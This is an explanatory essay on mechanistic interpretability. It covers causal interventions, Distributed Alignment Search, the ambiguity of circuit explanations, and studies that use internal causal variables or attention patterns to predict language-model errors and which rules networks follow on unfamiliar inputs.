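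1. **Treat the choice of part as a hypothesis.** A computation may belong to single neurons, features, circuits or patterns across many neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read details of a task from a population of neurons after leaving out those that individually responded to them.
2. **Separate information that is present from information that the network uses.**
3. **Separate causal relevance from causal role.**
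4. **Find out how the roles depend on one another.** A list of parts and their jobs does not show how the parts work together.
5. **Look for what stays the same** when the conditions or the individual components change, and reconsider the first choice of part if necessary.

Every interpretability result depends on how researchers measure it. For example, the outcome of patching can vary with how they alter the input and score the output.

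An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in matching regions of both halves of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When experimenters briefly silenced one region, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either region can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one would not have revealed this.

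### Swapping a causal variable

An interchange intervention tests whether some part of a network holds the value of a particular causal variable. Researchers run the network on two inputs, a base and a source. They run it on the base again, but force the chosen part to take the value it had on the source. They also make the same swap in their account of the computation. If the account is right, its output and the network's should agree.

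Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the test with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 for false or 1 for true, and it has two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. This happens only when both inputs are 1, so its output is always correct.

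A natural account of the network is that it stores the first input in h₁ and the second in h₂, then combines them, but this is wrong even though the network gets every ordinary input right. A test uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If the account were right, replacing the base's h₁ with the source's would change the first input to true, and the network would output "true". In fact, h₁ is 0.60 on the source and h₂ is 0.94 on the base, so the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network outputs "false".

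Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of swaps on which the account and the network agree:

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ 1{N(b; H ← H(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s))}, summed over every base b and source s

Here N is the network, A is the account, H is the part of the network, V is the causal variable that H supposedly holds, and n is the number of possible inputs. The arrow means that the experimenter sets H or V to the value it has on the source input. Each agreement counts as 1 and each disagreement as 0. The small network has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. It disagrees with the account only on the pair just described, so the IIA for h₁ is 15/16, or about 0.94. When there are too many inputs to try every pair, researchers test a random sample of pairs.

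The account fails because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Up to rounding, the combination 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁, and −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals x₂. If researchers swap the first combination instead of the first neuron, all 16 pairs agree. The network therefore does keep the inputs separate, but in these combinations rather than in individual neurons.

Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS, is a way of finding such combinations in larger networks. It replaces a set of activations h with

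h\* = R⁻¹(P₀Rh(b) + P₁Rh(s))

The matrix R rotates the activations into new coordinates. P₁ takes the coordinates that supposedly hold the causal variable from the source, and P₀ takes the rest from the base. R⁻¹ then rotates the combined result back, and the network continues from there. DAS adjusts R step by step to reduce the total disagreement between the network and the account after swaps, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as patching in transformed coordinates, some of which are set aside for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

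Geiger and colleagues used DAS on a network that receives four objects and reports whether the first two match each other exactly when the last two do. For example, it should answer "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D. In their main account, the network determines whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, the best rotation gave this account an IIA of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the best group of whole neurons found by search. A rival account, in which the network stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step, never scored above 0.55. Both accounts give the right answer on every input, so ordinary test scores could not distinguish them.

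A perfect score can leave open whether a network represents the variables in an account of it. In a second experiment, a version of BERT judged whether a sentence such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". An account with two causal variables, one for whether the sentence contains a negation and one for whether the first word implies the second, reached an IIA of 1.00. But the variable for the relation between the words split almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. At that point, BERT had apparently stored the pair of words rather than the relation between them. This could matter for an unfamiliar pair, because later layers would still have to work out the relation.

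These scores are the best of three runs and come from the swaps that DAS used to find the rotation, so they do not measure how well the rotation would predict new swaps. However, other researchers have since used causal variables to predict a language model's errors.

Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on random networks that had learned nothing and answered correctly only half the time. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could in networks with far more hidden neurons than inputs, because there were so many random combinations to search. The researchers took the experiment as a check that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The small-network result is reassuring, but the wide-network result suggests that a high IIA in a very wide network needs comparison with a random network of the same size.

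### Pearl's three levels

Pearl's three levels of causal question are association, intervention and counterfactual. An answer at one level is not enough to answer a question at the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the chatbot to comply anyway.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
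|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations in this layer predict refusal? | Someone can read refusal from the layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only refusal mechanism, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks |
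| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the model, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

In symbols, the first level compares p(y | h) with p(y), where y is refusal and h is the activations. The two could differ even if h doesn't cause refusal. For example, earlier layers might encode that a prompt mentions explosives, and this might affect h and refusal separately. The second level uses p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of refusal when a researcher sets the activations to h̃, so they no longer depend on what normally determines them.

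Counterfactual questions are usually the hardest, because a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient on the same day. A network seems to be an exception, since a researcher can rerun it on the same prompt with different activations. Joshi and colleagues still call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, partly because somebody has to specify what else stays fixed. Their view seems too pessimistic about specific changes to activations, which anyone with the weights can try. It is more convincing for claims about concepts. Adding a direction to the activations may make a model refuse, but that direction may mix refusal with something else, such as a general tendency towards short answers.

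Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers. About half could be read as going beyond what the method had established, often because of a word such as "encodes" or a phrase such as "the circuit". This was a pilot study, and its results depended on how the annotators interpreted ordinary verbs. A researcher who writes "encodes", for example, may mean only that a probe can read the information.

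Even a successful intervention shows only what happens on the inputs researchers tested. A safety team that uses it to predict how a model will respond to a new type of jailbreak has to assume that the same activations will matter there. No level in the table justifies that assumption. Probes have a similar limitation, because those trained on different datasets may find different directions for the same concept.

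### When several accounts pass the same tests

Evidence identifies an account if it rules out every rival that differs from it in a way that matters. The available tests determine what counts as a rival. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them will not reveal the difference, but bringing a magnet near them will.

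Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of one small network would pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The two methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

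Méloux and colleagues tested every possible part of the network with all the other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed "exclusive or" perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

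They also worked in the other direction, starting from two possible methods of computing "exclusive or" and searching for neurons that might hold the intermediate results. They found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including at least one for each method. They therefore could not use the strongest of the usual tests to determine which method the network used or where.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers left out circuits that used most of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

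These figures probably overstate the difficulty. Many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, because the network has only six hidden neurons. "Exclusive or" also has only four inputs apart from added noise, so there are few cases on which rival accounts could differ. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical operations at once, the number of accounts fell, at least up to four operations. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so it is hard to say how far the problem extends.

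Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits, meaning those with fewer parts, still left more than one candidate explanation. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation.

Predicting a network's output for a new input may not require knowing which of the remaining explanations is right, as long as they all predict the same output. But the 85 circuits only have to match on the inputs that the researchers tried. Because they are different calculations, their outputs could differ if an input were 0.5 instead of 0 or 1, or if further training changed some of the weights.

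This point was at issue in a dispute about DAS. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap may activate a dormant pathway, one that the network does not normally use. The swap then changes the output as predicted, but the resulting account misdescribes how the network usually works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such an account can still be useful for predicting and controlling the network. It can be useful for the kinds of input and swap that researchers have tested. But on a new kind of input, with no swap to activate the dormant pathway, the network's answer depends on the pathway it normally uses, so the account may predict that answer wrongly.

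### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more confident that there is something definite to find. They argue that a network can handle new inputs only if it has learned regularities in its training data, and that these regularities leave structure inside it. In their view, the steps the network takes from input to output, described in terms of this structure, explain its behaviour, and researchers can try to extract that explanation. They accept that some networks merely memorise answers or rely on a set of faulty shortcuts.

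An account of a network can be faithful in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. A table of answers could be behaviourally faithful to a calculator that multiplies, but not explanatorily faithful.

They also set three conditions for saying that activations represent a property, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and patching in activations from elsewhere must be able to make the network mistake an input for one with the property. Researchers can check these conditions with a probe, an ablation and a swap, respectively.

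The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued in 2024 that explaining an AI system one piece at a time does not show how the whole system works. They also argued that researchers can discover its overall organisation by coordinating several methods, as biologists do with living things.

The results of Méloux and colleagues do not refute either position. A network performs one definite series of calculations on each input, even if the usual tests cannot determine which short description of them is best. Combining methods should also rule out some accounts that pass one test on its own. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the best description depends partly on how precise it needs to be. They also treat the idea that people can understand how networks generalise as a conjecture, although one the field depends on.

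Their definition is also limited as a guide to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because it makes an account faithful over a particular range of data. Suppose a network had learned the rule that Aaronson and colleagues imagined, which swaps "cat" and "dog" when the corner pixel is yellow. An account that left out the pixel could match the network's activations at every layer on every photograph with a red corner. It would be explanatorily faithful over that range, but it would wrongly predict "cat" for a cat photograph with a yellow corner.

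## Predicting a language model's errors from its causal variables

An account that matches a network on every familiar input may be wrong about unfamiliar ones, but it could still help researchers predict where the network will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They took accounts that earlier researchers had supported with interventions and asked whether they could use the causal variables behind a language model's correct answers to familiar prompts to predict which of its answers to altered prompts were correct.

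The idea depends on two inferences, which Huang and colleagues describe as likely, not certain. The first is that a model that reliably solves a task probably has a systematic way of doing so. This fails if the model relies on shortcuts that happen to work on familiar prompts. The second is that if the model handles an altered prompt in the same way, its answer is probably right. This fails if a sound procedure starts from a mistake, as when a model looks up a city's country and has the wrong country stored.

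### Five tasks and ten alterations

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024.

| Task | What the model has to do | Causal variables | Alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies within a range | Whether the price is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | A different currency sign; typing errors |
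| IOI | Find the name that appears only once in a sentence about two people | Whether that name came first or second | Chinese names; a reworded question |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | The country | Labels in Japanese; example cities that all come from one country |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | The position of the chosen option | Options labelled Alfa to Delta instead of A to D; an extra option claiming that A is correct |
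| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages from the books; a reworded question |

Huang and colleagues selected alterations that made the model less accurate without changing the task. Rewording the IOI question had the largest effect, reducing accuracy from 98 to 71 per cent. Longer Harry Potter passages reduced it only from 97 to 96 per cent.

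For each test, the researchers assembled equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They scored each method of telling the two apart by its AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Confidence scores and ordinary probes

A language model gives a probability to every word, or part of a word, that it might write next. The cheapest way to judge an answer is to look at how probable the model made it:

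confidence = (1/n) × Σ log p(tⱼ), summed over the n words or parts of words t₁ to tₙ

This is a behavioural baseline because it uses only the model's outputs. Huang and colleagues calculated it for the opening words of each reply and, separately, for only the words that gave the answer. They also tried two settings of the temperature, which controls how even the probabilities are.

They compared this with an ordinary probe, which they trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activations at the last position in the prompt. Researchers often choose that position by convention, without knowing what the model computes there.

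### Counterfactual simulation

The first of the two new methods, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the causal variables that its answer should depend on. In PriceTag, the account of the model is

answer "yes" if (lower bound < price) and (price < upper bound)

Huang and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search to locate the two comparisons in layers 8 to 12, at the position of the item's price. The model might wrongly answer "yes" when an altered prompt asks whether a £12 item costs between £5 and £10.

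1. **Work out what the answer implies.** According to the account, the model should answer "yes" only if both comparisons came out true.
2. **Choose a familiar prompt that the model answered correctly.** For example, the model correctly answers "no" when an item costs $9 and the range is $2 to $6. The price is above the lower bound but not below the upper one.
3. **Swap in one comparison from the altered prompt.** The researchers rerun the familiar prompt, replacing the activations for the upper-bound comparison with those from the altered prompt. If those activations hold "true", the answer should change to "yes".
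4. **Repeat the swap with other familiar prompts**, and test the lower-bound comparison in the same way.

With k familiar prompts, the score for a causal variable is

score = (1/k) × Σ 1{answer after swap i = expected answer}

where each match counts as 1 and each mismatch as 0. In the example, £12 is not below £10. If the activations hold "false", or no clear value, many of the swaps will leave the answer at "no". The low score predicts, correctly, that the model's "yes" was a mistake.

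The method uses many familiar prompts because activations outside the causal variable also affect the output. In symbols, it estimates

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

Here Y is the output, V is the value of the causal variable on the altered prompt, and B is the rest of the activations, which come from the familiar prompts. E_B is the average over those prompts. A clearly represented value should produce the expected answer whatever B is, while a weakly represented one may do so only occasionally.

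This version needs a rule for finding the answer in each reply, and the rule for PriceTag must be written with some care because the model may reason at length before answering. A second version avoids the rule by averaging the log probability that the swapped runs give to each of the first n words of the expected reply. On PriceTag prompts with a new currency sign, the second version did much worse than the first, scoring 0.624 against 0.856.

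The method misses some errors when the expected answer comes from the model's own reply. If a model has firmly stored the wrong country for a city, swapping its country variable into other prompts will produce the same wrong country every time, so the wrong answer will get a high score. Such errors were probably a minority in RAVEL, because the method did well there.

### Value probing

Value probing reads the causal variable without any swaps. Researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, so that it learns to distinguish the variable's possible values from the activations. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the likeliest value:

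score = max over v of p(V = v | activations)

In PriceTag, the classifier might give a probability of 0.97 to "the price is below the upper bound", which suggests the model made the comparison properly. A probability of 0.55 would mean the activations lie near the boundary between "true" and "false", and would predict an error.

Unlike an ordinary probe, this classifier doesn't need examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare. It also avoids the k extra runs per prompt that counterfactual simulation requires.

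### Results on altered prompts

The table gives the AUC-ROC on the ten altered sets. The confidence column shows the best of the four confidence scores for each set, and the counterfactual simulation results come from the version that finds the answer in each reply.

| Altered set | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
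| PriceTag, typing errors | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 | 0.870 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| IOI, reworded | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.815 | 0.805 |
| RAVEL, Japanese labels | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.691 |
| RAVEL, examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU, option labels | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 | 0.777 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
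| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten sets, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. This appears to mean percentage points, because it averaged about 0.862 and the best single earlier method, a confidence score, averaged 0.723. Choosing the best earlier method for each set in hindsight would have given an average of about 0.80, reducing the lead to 6 points. Some of the leads on individual sets were also small. On the reworded Harry Potter prompts, the lead of 0.033 was smaller than the variation between runs.

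These differences were hard to predict from scores on unaltered prompts, where the ordinary probe averaged 0.88 over the five tasks and counterfactual simulation averaged 0.90. On the altered sets, the probe's average fell to 0.71.

Counterfactual simulation differs from the ordinary probe in both its procedure and the activations it uses. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the causal variables. This made almost no difference in MMLU and UnlearnHP, because the causal variable was already at the last position in the prompt. On the six altered sets from the other tasks, the average rose from about 0.70 to 0.81, which is good evidence that using the right activations helps, apart from any benefit of the swaps.

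Other activations can still be useful for prediction. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports predicting correctness with about 75 per cent accuracy from the activations of the first output token alone. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) found that they could predict how small transformers behave on unfamiliar inputs from observation, without intervention.

Confidence scores became less useful as the model made more mistakes. In one series of RAVEL tests, Huang and colleagues put two example cities from a single country before each question. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and the confidence score for its opening words had an AUC-ROC of 0.903. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent and the AUC-ROC to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation had an AUC-ROC of 0.93 in both cases.

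Counterfactual simulation gained least on MMLU, where the account of the model was least detailed. MMLU questions range from abstract algebra to international law, but the account covers only their multiple-choice format. The position variable can therefore show that the model has chosen the second option, but not whether that choice was well founded. With new option labels, counterfactual simulation scored slightly below the ordinary probe.

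On the longer Harry Potter passages, it reached 0.860, clearly below the 0.931 reached by a confidence score. But the confidence score did no better than guessing on the reworded Harry Potter prompts, so its success on the longer passages was not a reliable reason to prefer it.

Almost all of this evidence comes from one fairly small model. Huang and colleagues also tried unaltered RAVEL prompts on Llama-2-13b-chat, where counterfactual simulation scored 0.877, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence score. They did not run the method on a model with 70 billion weights because of the computing power required.

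### Strong causal effects with little predictive value

A causal variable can control the output and still predict errors poorly. Huang and colleagues measured the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of different places in the network and how well each place predicted correctness. In general, places with a higher IIA predicted correctness better, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 1. Some activations in earlier layers had strong effects on the answer but predicted correctness poorly.

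This is probably because the model computes these activations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. For example, a model could read a price correctly and then compare it wrongly with the upper bound. Changing the price would change the answer, but checking that the model had read the price correctly would not reveal the error. Similarly, Steel preferred to compare rats and people at late stages of a mechanism because an early stage may match even when a later one differs.

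### Checking an answer the model has already computed

Both new methods use the activations that the model computes on the new prompt, and counterfactual simulation may also use the model's answer. They can therefore predict whether an answer is right only once someone runs the model on that prompt, so nobody could have used them to work out in advance which Chinese names would cause errors.

Huang and colleagues check each new prompt for the familiar mechanism, so they only have to assume that the link from that mechanism to a correct answer still holds. Similarly, a gemmologist who measures the chromium in every new stone doesn't have to assume that the stone resembles earlier ones, only that the link from chromium to the red glow still holds.

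This is still useful because it can identify probable errors when nobody knows the right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that people who build tests for language models could use it to decide which examples to check by hand.

The equal numbers of right and wrong answers make the task look easier than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a method flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones. If a model is right 96 per cent of the time, 40 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. The method would flag 32 of those and 192 right answers, so only one flagged answer in seven would be wrong.

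The alterations also left the task unchanged. Huang and colleagues could not compare the prompts with Llama's training data, so they defined a prompt as out-of-distribution if it changes details that should not affect how the task is solved. They did not test prompts that need a different solution. For example, if a prompt asked whether a price was outside the range, the model could make both comparisons correctly and still answer wrongly by combining them in the usual way.

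### A test on computer programs

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) adapted both methods to models that classify computer programs as correct or incorrect. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then classified each one. The researchers checked the classifications by running the programs on test cases. The models' accuracy was mediocre, between 57 and 74 per cent when correct and incorrect programs were weighted equally.

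Each predictor was trained on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested on different problems in another. Predictors were also transferred between LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks. The table gives the AUC-ROC for predicting whether a verdict was right.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, new language | Qwen3-Coder, puzzles to practical tasks | Qwen3-Coder, practical tasks to puzzles | gpt-oss, new language |
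|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 | 0.536 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 | 0.646 |

The causal methods were the most robust for Qwen3-Coder when only the language changed. Across language pairs, value probing beat the better non-causal method for each pair (confidence or the ordinary probe) by an average of 0.042 ± 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. When Qwen3-Coder's predictors were moved from puzzles to practical tasks, all three methods that use activations did worse than guessing.

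The causal methods' advantage for Qwen3-Coder came mainly from recognising problems on which the model judged programs unreliably. When Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem, the methods were no better than the ordinary probe at finding the ones the model misjudged. They also had no advantage at predicting whether a program was correct.

These mixed results are consistent with the strong ones for PriceTag and IOI. Campos and colleagues assumed only that the model stores a "yes" or "no" verdict before answering, and had no account of how it reaches that verdict. Huang and colleagues also found little advantage on MMLU, where they too lacked an account of how the model reaches its answer.

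Campos and colleagues checked whether causal variables help simply because they reduce thousands of activations to a few numbers. For Qwen3-Coder, value probing with the six numbers that Distributed Alignment Search found scored between 0.70 and 0.75 in a new language. With six random combinations of activations, it scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so the choice of combinations mattered.

In gpt-oss, however, the combinations that controlled the verdict best were no better than random ones at predicting whether the verdict was right. In layers 17 to 21, swaps produced the intended verdict more than 90 per cent of the time, but value probing scored 0.52 to 0.58. Value probing did better in two earlier layers, where no more than 64 per cent of swaps worked. Campos and colleagues therefore chose layers by how well they predicted correctness on held-out examples, rather than by IIA.

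## Predicting which rule a network will follow on new inputs

The methods Huang and colleagues tested can flag a doubtful answer only after the model has run on the new prompt. It would be more useful to examine a network on familiar inputs and predict how it will treat a kind of input it has never received. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a goal for interpretability, but describes detecting failures on new kinds of input as a significant challenge still. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, attempted such predictions with small transformers. They chose tasks in which two rules give the same answer on every training example but differ on other inputs.

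### Counting and nesting

In the main task, a network reads a string of opening and closing parentheses and answers "true" or "false". Let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols, c(j) the number of closing ones, and n the length of the string. The two rules are

- counting rule: true if o(n) = c(n)
- nesting rule: true if o(n) = c(n), and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j

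The nesting rule is the ordinary one for parentheses in arithmetic, where nothing can close before it has opened. The rules disagree about the string `())(()`:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opened so far, o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closed so far, c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The string has three opening and three closing parentheses, so the counting rule gives "true". But by position 3 there have been more closing parentheses than opening ones, so the nesting rule gives "false". Li and colleagues call such a position a violation.

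Half of the training strings were properly nested, so both rules gave "true", and the other half had unequal totals, so both gave "false". A network could therefore get every training string right with either rule. The unfamiliar test set consisted of 1,000 strings with equal totals in the wrong order. The counting rule accepts all of these strings and the nesting rule rejects them all, so the share that a network rejects indicates which rule it is following.

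Li and colleagues trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also varied the starting weights, the order of the training data and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero during training. Every network scored at least 99 per cent on familiar strings.

On the unfamiliar strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule without exception, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, rejected at least 90 per cent of the strings, but only three rejected every string. Li and colleagues describe the networks as clustering around systematic rules, which slightly overstates the pattern, since about two thirds of the 270 networks fell between these extremes. Many of the deeper networks tended towards the nesting rule but did not follow it consistently.

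### Heads that mark violations

An attention head gives each earlier position a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from there. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the marker that ends the string, where the network produces its answer. They counted a head as tracking violations on a string if some threshold t separates the violations from the other positions, in either direction:

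- attention to position j is at least t exactly when o(j) < c(j), or
- attention to position j is at least t exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j)

In the string above, a head would be tracking violations if it gave position 3 a weight of 0.5 and the other five positions 0.1 each, or if it gave position 3 a weight of 0.05 and the others 0.19 each. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both sorts of position.

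Nearly all the hierarchical heads belonged to one of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations. A sign-matching head gives more attention to violations if the string ends in one, and to the other positions if it does not. Among the networks that had hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent only the violation-detecting type and 8 per cent both.

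Such heads are likely to accompany the nesting rule, because a network that compares the two totals has no obvious use for the locations of violations. Every training string with a violation also has unequal totals, so that information is redundant in training. A head that marks violations anyway suggests that the network has learned something about nesting.

The expectation was largely correct. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected more than half of the unfamiliar ones. The absence of such a head was weaker evidence, because only 68 per cent of the networks that rejected more than half had one. Other researchers had already shown that a transformer can check nesting without a hierarchical attention pattern, by spreading its attention evenly over the string.

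However, depth and weight decay also affect which rule a network learns, and both are known from the training settings without looking inside the network. Li and colleagues compared the predictors on held-out networks. The table gives the AUC-ROC for identifying networks in the nesting cluster.

| Predictor | Held-back networks chosen at random | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
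|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks trained with familiar settings, the settings predicted which rule a network would follow better than its internal structure did. Internal structure was the better predictor only for an unseen combination of settings, where the settings were almost useless. This may be because weight decay pushes networks with one or three layers towards counting but those with two layers towards nesting, so its effect at one depth is a poor guide to its effect at another.

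The statistics in the middle row predicted the rule at least as well as the hierarchical heads did. They include the largest attention weight and the average position that a head attends to, and calculating them doesn't require the idea of nesting. This is evidence against the view that prediction requires interpretation.

### Forming questions

The idea of training networks on ambiguous examples came from research on grammar. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The correct English rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, but a simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, also fitted the training questions. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", an example from later work on the same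 task. The correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the simpler one gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

These were recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time. Engineers often treat two varieties, the GRU and the LSTM, as interchangeable. With one type of attention, the typical GRU chose the main auxiliary for 78 per cent of the test sentences and the typical LSTM for 5 per cent. McCoy, Frank and Linzen suspected that the LSTM could count words more easily because some of its internal numbers can grow without limit. Limiting those numbers raised the LSTM's figure to 43 per cent, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its figure to 54 per cent.

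Knowing a network's design therefore helped to predict how a change would affect which rule it followed. But design alone did not determine the rule, because runs of a third variety that differed only in their random seed ranged from 17 to 90 per cent.

Li and colleagues used the same task to study such differences in 79 transformers that had the same design and differed essentially only in their seeds. All 79 were perfect on familiar sentences. The sign that a network would follow the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences was an attention head in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention, just before the network began its question, on at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Fifty-nine networks had such a head, and 76 per cent of them mostly followed the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the networks that mostly followed the correct rule,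 85 per cent had such a head.

These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with the head followed the correct rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. Knowing whether a network has the head improves prediction modestly. Someone who predicted the correct rule for all 79 networks would be right in about 53 cases, while someone who predicted it only for networks with the head would be right in about 57.

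The prediction may be weaker than for parentheses because the sign is ambiguous. In every familiar sentence, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary passes the same test as a head that attends to the main one. Strings of parentheses don't have this problem because violations occupy recognisable positions even in the training data.

### Ablating the heads

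Li and colleagues tested whether the parentheses networks depended on these attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed substantially, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

After the ablation, networks with violation-detecting heads rejected fewer of the unfamiliar strings, as expected if those heads help carry out the nesting rule, but networks with sign-matching heads rejected more. Having a sign-matching head correlated with following the nesting rule about as strongly as having a violation-detecting head did, yet sign-matching attention had been making the networks follow the rule less. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they ablated one head at a time and when they replaced each head's attention with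 its average.

This reversal is limited as a warning about prediction because it appears when researchers sort the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, and heads can change type. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour a predictor could observe, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. The heads that suppress the rule also predict it, but identifying them requires running the network on unfamiliar strings.

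The gap between familiar and unfamiliar strings is a bigger problem for the usual practice of testing an account by ablation. Across the networks, the effect of ablation on familiar strings correlated at only 0.24 with its effect on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who saw accuracy barely fall on familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns did not matter.

Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar inputs but are unreliable on new ones. Part of the gap may also have a simpler explanation. Comparing the totals is enough to classify every familiar string, so a network that could still compare totals but no longer detect violations would lose accuracy only on strings where the rules disagree.

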